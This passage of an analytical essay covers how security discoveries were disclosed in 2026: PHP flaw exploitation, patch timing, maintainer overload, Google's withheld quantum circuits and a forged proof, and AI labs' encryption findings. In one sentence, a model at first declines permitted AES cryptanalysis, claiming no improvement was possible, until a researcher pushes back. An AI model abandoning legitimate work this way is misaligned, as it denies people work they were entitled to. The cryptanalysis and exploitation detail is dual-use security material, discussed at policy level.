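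Amazon found attempts to exploit the flaw dating back to 17 October, before the leak, which slightly supports Lorenc's argument. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. The security company Sophos announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*.

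GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the most precise count. By 28 October the company had recorded 209,276 attempts on its monitoring systems and two successes, both from one address and against servers GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. In the most serious report, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) wrote on the same day that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. If that is correct, a capable group succeeded where most attackers failed. Whittaker concluded two days later that site owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking.

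Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted, which is hard to tell because fast patching and an exaggerated threat would both lead to few break-ins. The difficulty of the attack clearly helped limit break-ins, as did the decision to withhold working attack code. According to the security practitioner Sanabria, two firms, Calif and Trail of Bits, apparently had working code and kept it private, while the public versions did not appear to work. Withholding the method may have protected more people that week than hiding the existence of the flaws did.

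A further flaw got much less protection. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the PHP Foundation thought exploiting it required a very unlikely combination of settings and left it for a routine release. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that on 19 November PHP was preparing critical updates for a flaw that had become public on 23 October. This was apparently the same flaw. If so, attackers could read about it for almost four weeks before users had an official patch.

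### What a patch gives away

A patch has to be public to be useful, so anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the change often points to the mistake. On 17 July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a program that runs many websites, released an emergency patch, and attackers were using the flaw it fixed about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The PHP flaws took much longer to exploit. GreyNoise first saw a successful attack a week after the patch, so the interval depends heavily on how hard a flaw is to exploit. Maintainers can't count on having a week, though, and AI models that are good at finding flaws are probably also good at identifying them from patches.

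The hazard ends when users install the patch, and some maintainers have more control over that than others. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how WordPress forced automatic updates on affected sites. Wordfence, which sells firewalls for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers on the day of the patch and scheduled the same protection for its free users 30 days later. This tiered access by price left free users exposed during the most dangerous weeks.

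Fixing a flaw in PHP depends on thousands of separate operators. Many of them spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the patch, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). One analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive any patch. The networking company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get one. Coordinated disclosure left the owners of these systems worse off, because the patch gave attackers information without protecting the owners. They would have to move to a newer version or take the system off the internet. PHP is therefore a weaker example than it first appears of a hazard that a single maintainer can remove.

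### More reports than people can read

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of software security, but Anthropic says the limit is now how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. Daubois (2026) reports in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a real vulnerability or could not be reproduced. The team closed about seven reports for every flaw it published, and still had a backlog. AI has made reports much easier to write, but the team needs as long to rule out a false report as to confirm a real one.

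Even a modest excess of reports is enough to make a disclosure deadline unworkable. Suppose a team can handle 10 reports a week and receives 15. The queue grows by 5 a week, so after 26 weeks it contains 130 reports, or 13 weeks of work. If the team reads them in order, each new report will reach its 90-day deadline at about the time somebody first opens it. Researchers would have to choose between publishing flaws that nobody has had time to fix and granting extensions so often that the deadline has no effect.

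In practice, teams try to deal with dangerous flaws first instead of reading reports strictly in order. But Daubois says reporters most often gloss over a flaw's impact, which determines its severity. A flaw in PHP remained a lower priority for two years because nobody had shown what an attacker could do with it.

The PHP team uses one of OpenAI's restricted models to test whether a reported attack succeeds and to group reports with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. The team got access to Claude Mythos mostly through personal connections, so smaller projects without such connections may receive the reports but not the tools. The PHP Foundation has also hired people. Barron (2026) writes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that one of them has the job of handling reports that help improve PHP but don't describe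 security flaws.

Finders could do more of the checking themselves, as Anthropic did when it paid for outside review, or send patches with their reports. They could also limit their reports to what maintainers can handle, but this would leave more flaws that the finder knows about and nobody is fixing. The 90-day deadline doesn't cover those flaws, because it starts only when the finder sends a report. A dated hash would at least let outsiders work out afterwards how long the finder had waited.

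## The code-breaking quantum circuits that Google withheld in 2026

In mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on a common form of encryption by about a factor of ten. Google published the resource requirements in March 2026 but withheld the method, and a researcher in France published an equivalent method two months later. Although a person made this discovery, not a machine, the case is included because it provides a rare measurement of how long a withheld result stays secret.

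### What the circuits do

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, much web traffic and many software updates. Breaking it means finding a secret number that connects two points on a curve. This might take an ordinary computer billions of years, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. A large quantum computer could find the number quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

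A quantum circuit is the sequence of operations that a quantum computer carries out. The resources it needs depend mainly on two quantities. The number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, determines how large the machine must be. The number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive kind of operation, largely determines how long the attack takes. Gidney improved point addition, which combines two points on the curve into a third and which the attack repeats many times.

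Nobody has a computer that could run the attack. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits (Bischoff, 2026, *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*). More efficient circuits still matter because they bring forward the date when a machine will be large enough, and replacing encryption takes years. Google plans to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in 2029, and a draft US standard would disallow the older methods only after 2035. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Up to 2.3 million bitcoins may be vulnerable and dormant, and an upgrade can't protect coins whose owners have lost access to them.

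### What Google published

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated the resources needed for two versions of the full attack. One needs under 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other under 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that either version could run on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the machine did the preparatory work in advance, it could find a private key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment in progress.

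The accompanying zero-knowledge proof covers only a single point addition, which needs 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates in one version and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates in the other. Some accounts, including Bischoff's, give these smaller figures as the requirements for breaking the encryption. The full attack takes 28 additions, each of which needs another 196,608 gates to look up points in a table. The version with fewer gates therefore needs 28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608), or about 64 million gates, which is within Google's limit of 70 million. The full attack needs only 16 more qubits than one addition, because each addition reuses the same qubits.

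Gidney had published similar improvements before and planned to publish these, but recalls that this time there was pushback. If a code-breaking machine arrived within a few years, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption by then, and the details could help attackers more than defenders. Gidney thought a machine was unlikely to arrive that soon but put the chance above 10%. Publishing the circuits' resource requirements with a proof was a compromise.

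Babbush and colleagues defend the compromise as coordinated disclosure. People who find software flaws often extend the embargo when a flaw is hard to fix, as this one is. They published the computing resources the circuits need because people who overestimate them may put off replacing their encryption. They supplied a proof because an unsupported claim could by itself frighten a cryptocurrency's owners and lower its value. Google consulted the US government beforehand, and Google Research urged other teams in its announcement to follow the same practice.

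### What the proof establishes

Google wrote a public program that takes the secret circuit as its input. The program computes a hash of the circuit and uses the circuit's contents to generate 9,024 test additions, so the researchers could not pick easy ones. It then simulates the circuit on every test, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can simulate the circuit because, on any single input, it behaves much like conventional logic. Other software produces a short proof that the program ran and the circuit passed, and anyone can check this proof.

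A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass every test with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors, so a circuit that is nearly always right is good enough.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof doesn't cover the rest of the attack. For example, the proof doesn't show how errors build up over 28 additions. If each addition went wrong on 1% of inputs, about a quarter of the values could be wrong by the end, and an attacker might have to run the algorithm more than once. This gap is fairly small because the remaining steps are standard. The estimate of half a million physical qubits is less certain, because nobody has kept error rates low enough on a machine of that size.

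Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm, also objected that outsiders could verify the claim but not study the circuit, improve it or look for mistakes in the wider reasoning. It worried that less trustworthy groups would use the same method of disclosure. Yet it advised all its clients to build new systems with post-quantum cryptography, so at least one sceptical defender accepted the warning without seeing the details. The firm also asked independent teams to reproduce the result, which is normal scientific practice, but publishing a successful reproduction would end the secrecy.

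### The forged proof

The proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof. In April 2026 Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits forged one without a quantum computer, by exploiting bugs in Google's program. The firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the program didn't check the codes that identify each operation, and certain invalid codes made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as input and output, which let Ryan erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't.

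Google's original verification code accepted the forged proof of a point addition with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit behind it used almost 6 million of them. Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version of the code on 15 April, and the bugs did not affect their scientific claims.

Until the correction, though, the proof alone gave readers no way to tell a real improvement from a fake. If Google had published the circuits, other researchers could have counted the gates themselves. As Trail of Bits observes, a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust. Readers no longer have to trust the quantum researchers, but they have to trust the programming language, the compiler and the proof software. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program that did the checking.

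### Schrottenloher's match

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, published complete circuits with code that anyone can run. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Google's figures in the table are the upper limits from its proof, and the resources needed for a full attack are calculated in the same way for both sets of circuits.

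| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Qubits, full attack | Toffoli gates, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 1,208 | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,441 | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 1,462 | 58 million |

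The main idea came from a paper on a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems, which Google's team had published a few months before the announcement. That algorithm and the code-breaking one both depend heavily on multiplication, and the paper had explained how to multiply using fewer qubits. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could work out the secret from its earlier papers, and didn't expect it to last the year.

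In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) counts 63 days until the first public match of the circuits Google withheld. Bischoff's figure of "only a few days" doesn't fit the dates of the two papers. Somebody may have found the circuits earlier and kept quiet.

Schrottenloher might have found the circuits without Google's announcement. Nobody published a match in the roughly ten months between Gidney getting the result and Google announcing it, but the multiplication paper came out only in October 2025, so other researchers had the key technique for little more than half of that time. Schrottenloher had also co-written another paper on quantum attacks on elliptic curves earlier in 2026.

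*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to reduce a circuit's qubit count multiplied by its Toffoli gate count. By 26 July the best entry used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, and its score was less than half of Google's. The contest's task was somewhat easier because the circuit received one of the two points as ordinary data, but a version adapted for the real attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, still below both of Google's figures. Long and colleagues caution that the two teams counted resources differently. A later paper from the contest, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), reports repaired circuits that are also below the limits for Google's low-gate version.

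Within four months of the announcement, anyone could download circuits about as good as the withheld ones, and probably better. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest's paper.

### Gidney's case against the method

Gidney enjoyed the experiment but concluded, on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, that "We should just publish openly." One reason is publicity, which Gidney thinks could easily increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold in a field as small as quantum computing. Google's paper led directly to one public challenge to build better point-addition circuits. Open publication might have attracted competitors too, but they would have had less of a puzzle to solve.

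Knowing that a solution exists also helps researchers find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Google revealed both that a solution existed and its exact qubit and gate counts, which gave other researchers a target.

Gidney's remaining reason is the signalling hazard described earlier: publishing the proof reveals whom to threaten. This was the least pressing danger in 2026, when nobody had a machine that could run the circuits. Someone who held such a secret could also publish the proof anonymously, since it is convincing no matter who releases it, though in a field this small, colleagues might guess who did.

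Withholding the circuits had little practical benefit because nobody could have run the attack during the two months they were secret. Under the earlier exposure model, the secrecy prevented no exposure. It would have protected people only if it had lasted until a suitable machine existed and they had replaced their encryption. Even if the secret had lasted ten times as long, it would have ended in 2027, before Google's own deadline for replacing its encryption.

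### How far the result generalises

Two months is probably a short rediscovery time, because the key technique was already in print. To keep the circuits secret for longer, Google would also have had to withhold its paper on optimisation, which had no obvious connection with code-breaking. Hazard reviewers who examine one finding at a time could easily miss this kind of link. But a company that withheld every useful technique for multiplication would withhold much of its ordinary research.

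Few people can do this work, which should slow rediscovery, but those few know the same literature and may already be working on the same problem. Goertzel, in *Google’s Quantum Crypto Paper Tells You Quite a Lot*, guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 groups had the highest expertise, and that a team of three to five specialists would need 6 to 12 months to come within two or three times Google's gate counts. Schrottenloher, the sole author of his paper, beat Google's gate counts in two months.

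It also helped that a computer can check a proposed circuit automatically, so people and AI agents can try many variations and keep the ones that work. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, used this approach to find a new design for modular inversion, usually the most resource-intensive part of point addition, and published it in October. Many software flaws are also easy to test, but testing a dangerous change to a virus requires making the virus and studying it in a laboratory. Google's experience is therefore better evidence about withheld code and mathematics, including the weaknesses that AI found in encryption in late 2026, than about withheld biology.

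In a comment under Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a reader recalls a faster example from 2017. The discoverers of an attack on conventional encryption announced it without details, and somebody else worked out the method within a week.

### The comparison with nuclear fission

Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, has made the case for secrecy by comparing the field to nuclear physics. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need but did not publish the answer, although physicists had published the latest results on fission the year before. In late 2025 Aaronson predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that people who estimate the resources needed to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing, if only to avoid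 helping adversaries. He added that this point might already have passed.

Aaronson thought of the comparison again when he heard about Google's plan, but the cryptographers and security experts he most respects strongly disagreed. They told him that decades of experience supported publication, and that people still using vulnerable systems might need a scare. Aaronson also doubted that the circuits would stay secret for long.

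The comparison supports a stricter policy than Google's. Frisch and Peierls withheld their estimate, which would have told other governments that a bomb was feasible, while Google published its estimate and withheld the method. If Gidney is right that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, Google's estimate may have been more important to hide than its method. But companies and governments need the estimate to decide how quickly to replace their encryption, whereas few people in 1940 could have used Frisch and Peierls's figure to protect themselves from a bomb.

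## What Anthropic and OpenAI published and withheld about encryption in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI models found weaknesses in encryption themselves, whereas a person had designed Google's code-breaking circuits, which no existing machine can run. The models' developers handled similar findings in three ways. In July Anthropic published two attacks in full. In November it gave outside cryptographers two weeks with a set of results on post-quantum encryption before publishing them. In December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in encryption people use today and would keep the methods secret.

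| Finding | Risk to encryption in use | Who knew before the public | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK signatures and a shortened AES (July) | None | HAWK's designers, academics, the US government, industry partners | Published in full |
| Lattice cryptography (November) | Theoretical, because the attack costs far too much to run | Several outside cryptographers, the US government | Published after 14 days |
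| Unnamed encryption in use (December) | Real, though the companies see no immediate threat | The US government, which told Britain, and at least one other company | Existence announced, methods and exact dates withheld |

### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or program comes from the person who claims to have sent it. HAWK is a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. By 2026 it had reached the third round of a contest run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, and experts had examined it for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that also found thousands of software flaws, found a better attack in about 60 hours. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited, and it roughly halves the scheme's strength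 in bits.

Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work. For HAWK's smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

The other July result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version Mythos worked on scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often study shortened versions to gauge the full one's safety margin. Mythos made the best attack of its type on a 7-round version between 200 and 800 times faster. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

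Neither result put anyone at risk, since nobody uses HAWK and the AES attack stops three rounds short of the full cipher. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list when it released the papers on 28 July. It also gave the US government and industry partners advance copies. Its reason for publishing was the usual one in cryptography, that designers submit schemes so that other people will attack them before anyone depends on them. Publishing was an easy decision and the right one, because NIST might otherwise have standardised a scheme much weaker than it looked.

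How the model found the attacks matters more for the later decisions. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. The researcher who supervised the HAWK work wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography. The model at first declined to attack AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and made progress only after a researcher told it that models give up too easily. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and combined well-known tools. Other people with a comparable model and a similar budget could probably have found it too.

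The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Anthropic also mentioned attacks that it was still trying to understand but planned to publish, including one that breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of a lightweight cipher in under an hour on a desktop computer. But it asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and thought that universities, governments and industry would have to answer this together.

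### The lattice papers

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest a given spot, seem very hard even for a quantum computer. NIST chose two standards that rely on this difficulty: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose points follow an extra algebraic pattern. The pattern keeps keys short, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

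Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm that does so. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, an exponential algorithm might take 2ⁿ steps and a quasi-polynomial one n^(log₂ n) steps. At n = 256, these come to 2²⁵⁶ and 2⁶⁴. Doubling n to 512 multiplies the exponential number of steps by 2²⁵⁶ and the quasi-polynomial number by only 2¹⁷. Cryptographers want an attacker's work to grow exponentially.

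These formulas leave out the constants, which are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks require vastly less computation and are already infeasible. The new algorithm's advantage also appears as n grows, but stronger versions of the standards keep n fixed at 256 and add more components to the lattice instead.

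Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using an ordinary computer. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the case for them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the company's summary that the work has no practical consequences for today's systems but lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices. Scott Aaronson was gloomier, because researchers often manage to reduce bad constants. CIRG also expects improvements soon, but it thinks the open question is whether they will make the actual standards easier to break.

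Publishing carried the risk that organisations hearing of a weakness in the new encryption might put off adopting it, and so stay longer on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. CIRG's assessment, released on the same day as the papers, addressed this risk. It advised everyone to continue the move, choose the highest security level their application can support, and build systems in which a single scheme is easy to replace. It also encouraged combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. The two weeks of private sharing were useful because they allowed readers to get an outside estimate of the danger along with the result. Readers would have had less reason to trust an estimate from Anthropic alone.

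### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG has 21 members, nearly all at universities or research institutes in North America, Europe and Singapore. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Green of Johns Hopkins. The group reviews advances in code-breaking and advises on how to disclose a break, tell the people it affects and plan for replacements. Its work is close to an expert hazard review for a single subject.

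The group's members serve in a personal capacity. At least four list a tie to a company: IBM, the investment firm a16z, the cryptography firm QEDIT, and Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Such ties are normal in the field and not very worrying. The group's reliance on the AI companies limits its independence more. It assessed what Anthropic chose to show it, and only "several" members received the results on 16 November. The group doesn't explain on its website who funds it, how it picks members, or what they promise in return for early access.

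The assessment reads as independent. In it, CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attempt. A bank can learn little from Anthropic's published successes about which encryption to choose, but it could learn a good deal from a long list of failed attacks on a particular scheme, and such a list would give attackers little help. CIRG also disclosed that its check of the machine's discovery relied partly on AI models, which it used to optimise the attack and estimate its cost.

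That first assessment covers only the lattice papers. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian understands that the people who know about the December weaknesses are sworn to secrecy. He writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) that anyone who speaks out risks losing access to the most important event of their career. A CIRG member who has seen those weaknesses might therefore be unable to say so publicly.

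### The rumours of late November

The lattice results did not stay secret for the full two weeks. Aaronson had heard about them, and in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) he recalls telling commenters who asked on his blog that there was almost certainly a cat in the bag. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous secrets, which he likened to venomous snakes and live Ebola, and he could neither confirm nor dismiss them. On 26 November *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough. There were also rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would undermine much of modern encryption.

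CIRG's website then appeared, with a list of famous names and a promise of a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, observes that people took the existence of a group meant to calm everyone as evidence of a catastrophe. In Bostrom's terms, this was an attention hazard. It was hard to avoid because a review group that forms during a crisis will look like part of it. CIRG should have less trouble next time because it already exists.

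Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title, which would let him prove later that he had known it. Michael DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Fable to guess titles until one produced the same hash. This worked because titles are short and predictable, and Hoskinson had not added the usual long random number. The title named the type of quantum algorithm and the kinds of lattice it works on, so anyone in the field who read it knew the main result, and Anthropic published that day.

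Knodel thinks commentators should have waited for the planned disclosure. Aaronson thinks Anthropic should have released the paper as soon as the rumours started, since it threatened nobody. Both have a point, but Aaronson's seems stronger for this result. By 26 November the cryptographers had had the papers for ten days, and publishing a few days early would have made the assessment slightly less polished. The delay let people imagine something worse. Some of them attacked Aaronson for it, and one demanded that his university fire him.

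### Two American notices on one day

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the US government issued two notices about a different discovery. One came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It told operators of systems that hold classified information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption in use, and that these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat".

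The NSA issued the other notice jointly with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In it, the agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

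The notices are compatible once you consider who each was written for. Spies are already recording encrypted traffic, and some government secrets must be kept for decades. A weakness that becomes usable in 2032 is therefore a serious problem for a defence ministry today, while a bank customer can wait for an update. But the second notice ruled out only a danger that was "immediate and widespread". The danger could still have been immediate but narrow, or widespread but ten years off, and the public could not tell which the agencies had in mind. The agencies also consulted the companies whose models found the weaknesses, so their assessment was not an outside opinion.

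Neither notice made clear whether it referred to the lattice papers. This was a bad omission because the lattice papers cast doubt on the new encryption, while the unnamed discoveries cast doubt on the old encryption. The only hints Matishak and Martin could offer were that the NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural and that its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, clarified to journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, ones currently in use. He called it new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse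 referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The prime minister's office agreed that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). A second government's confirmation is some further evidence, but it is unclear whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves or were relying on the United States.

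NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement late on 3 December. In it, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the older ones, but did not address the private disclosures. Soghoian complains that NIST did not link to the statement from its home page.

Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti calls such a warning from the NSA quite rare (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts told Geller they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while cybersecurity shares soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026,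 *The world is not ending*).

### The joint statement of 5 December

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same short statement. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and no software patch can correct them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

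Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They also moved up the date for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

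In the statement, the companies mostly defend the research. They say they test what their models can do to encryption so that they know before releasing the models, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They gave no separate reason for withholding the discovery dates. They may have withheld them because a date would help a rival work out which generation of model could find the weaknesses.

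As part of a coordinated effort, the White House circulated the statement with one from the director of national intelligence. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the discoveries break the affected encryption or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Constantin (2026) makes the companies' reassurance a little harder to rely on, reporting in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that Axios learned AI labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption if they had more computing power. This is consistent with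 "no immediate threat", because nobody could carry out such an attack yet. But it would mean that the remaining obstacle is getting enough money and chips, and the governments that most want to read other people's messages have plenty of both.

### What the precautions give away

Outsiders began guessing at once. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, posted that his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with an ordinary computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was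 "broken", though cryptographers can use that word when an attack is merely faster than it should be. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everyone was reading too much into the notices. Soghoian, who collected these remarks, warns that some of them may not be based on inside information.

The guesses may also be wrong. The NSA doesn't call any of the algorithms broken in its guidance. It also doesn't currently approve any of them for national security systems, which is reason enough to remove them.

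Defenders' schedules also hint at where the flaws are. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter of 7 December, reports that the Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, about three months later. Cloudflare has moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, and Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, hopes to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February. Anyone deciding where to search will notice how soon Chrome is dropping P-256, though these dates don't prove that it is the weak point, since browsers would have had to retire it eventually.

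A software patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and a hurried migration similarly reveals a weakness over a longer period. The companies are still withholding the method, but people who follow the field closely may already partly know the general area of the weakness. Those who don't are mostly ordinary operators, who now have to replace everything at once because nobody will tell them what to replace first. Soghoian expects this to be expensive and disruptive, and compares it to preparing for the year 2000 without the years of planning.

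There is a decent case, then, for naming the affected algorithms and keeping only the method secret. But Gidney observes that knowing a solution exists is sometimes most of what a solver needs, and naming the algorithms would narrow the search further. Which argument is stronger depends on how hard the attack is to find once somebody knows which algorithms to examine. Only people who have seen the method can judge that, including those who chose not to name the algorithms.

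### How soon somebody else will find the weaknesses

Withholding the method helps only if it stays secret until people replace the encryption. For the two companies' own systems, that means about seven months, until the middle of 2027. American and British authorities want organisations to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), so protecting everyone who meets that goal would take about four years of secrecy. No upgrade can protect messages that spies have already recorded. If the weaknesses affect the encryption that hides messages, the method would have to stay secret for as long as those messages are sensitive. If the weaknesses affect only signatures, the danger ends when people stop accepting the old signatures.

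The best public evidence about rediscovery time is that Anthropic and OpenAI reported such discoveries within months of each other. Neither company will give exact dates, but in a July post Anthropic called the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest it had found so far. Unless that was misleading, it discovered a weakness in encryption now in use between 28 July and 2 December. OpenAI said its discovery came "in recent months".

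Suppose the second company took four months to match the first and had the same chance of doing so each month. If such a company needed three years on average, it would succeed within four months only about 11% of the time. If it needed six months on average, it would do so about 49% of the time. The evidence therefore favours the six-month average by nearly 5 to 1, which is worth taking seriously but far from conclusive.

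The two companies worked separately, but their models are probably similar in strength, learned from much the same literature, and reached this level at about the same time. Anthropic's July post had also made it public that an AI model could do research of this kind. A group with weaker models might need much longer, depending mainly on how fast its models improve. But a group that found the same thing and kept quiet would not show up in the evidence.

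The statement also leaves open whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, the episode does not directly measure how long rediscovery takes. It would suggest that old encryption has several weaknesses that current models can find, and keeping two of them secret would do little to protect against the rest.

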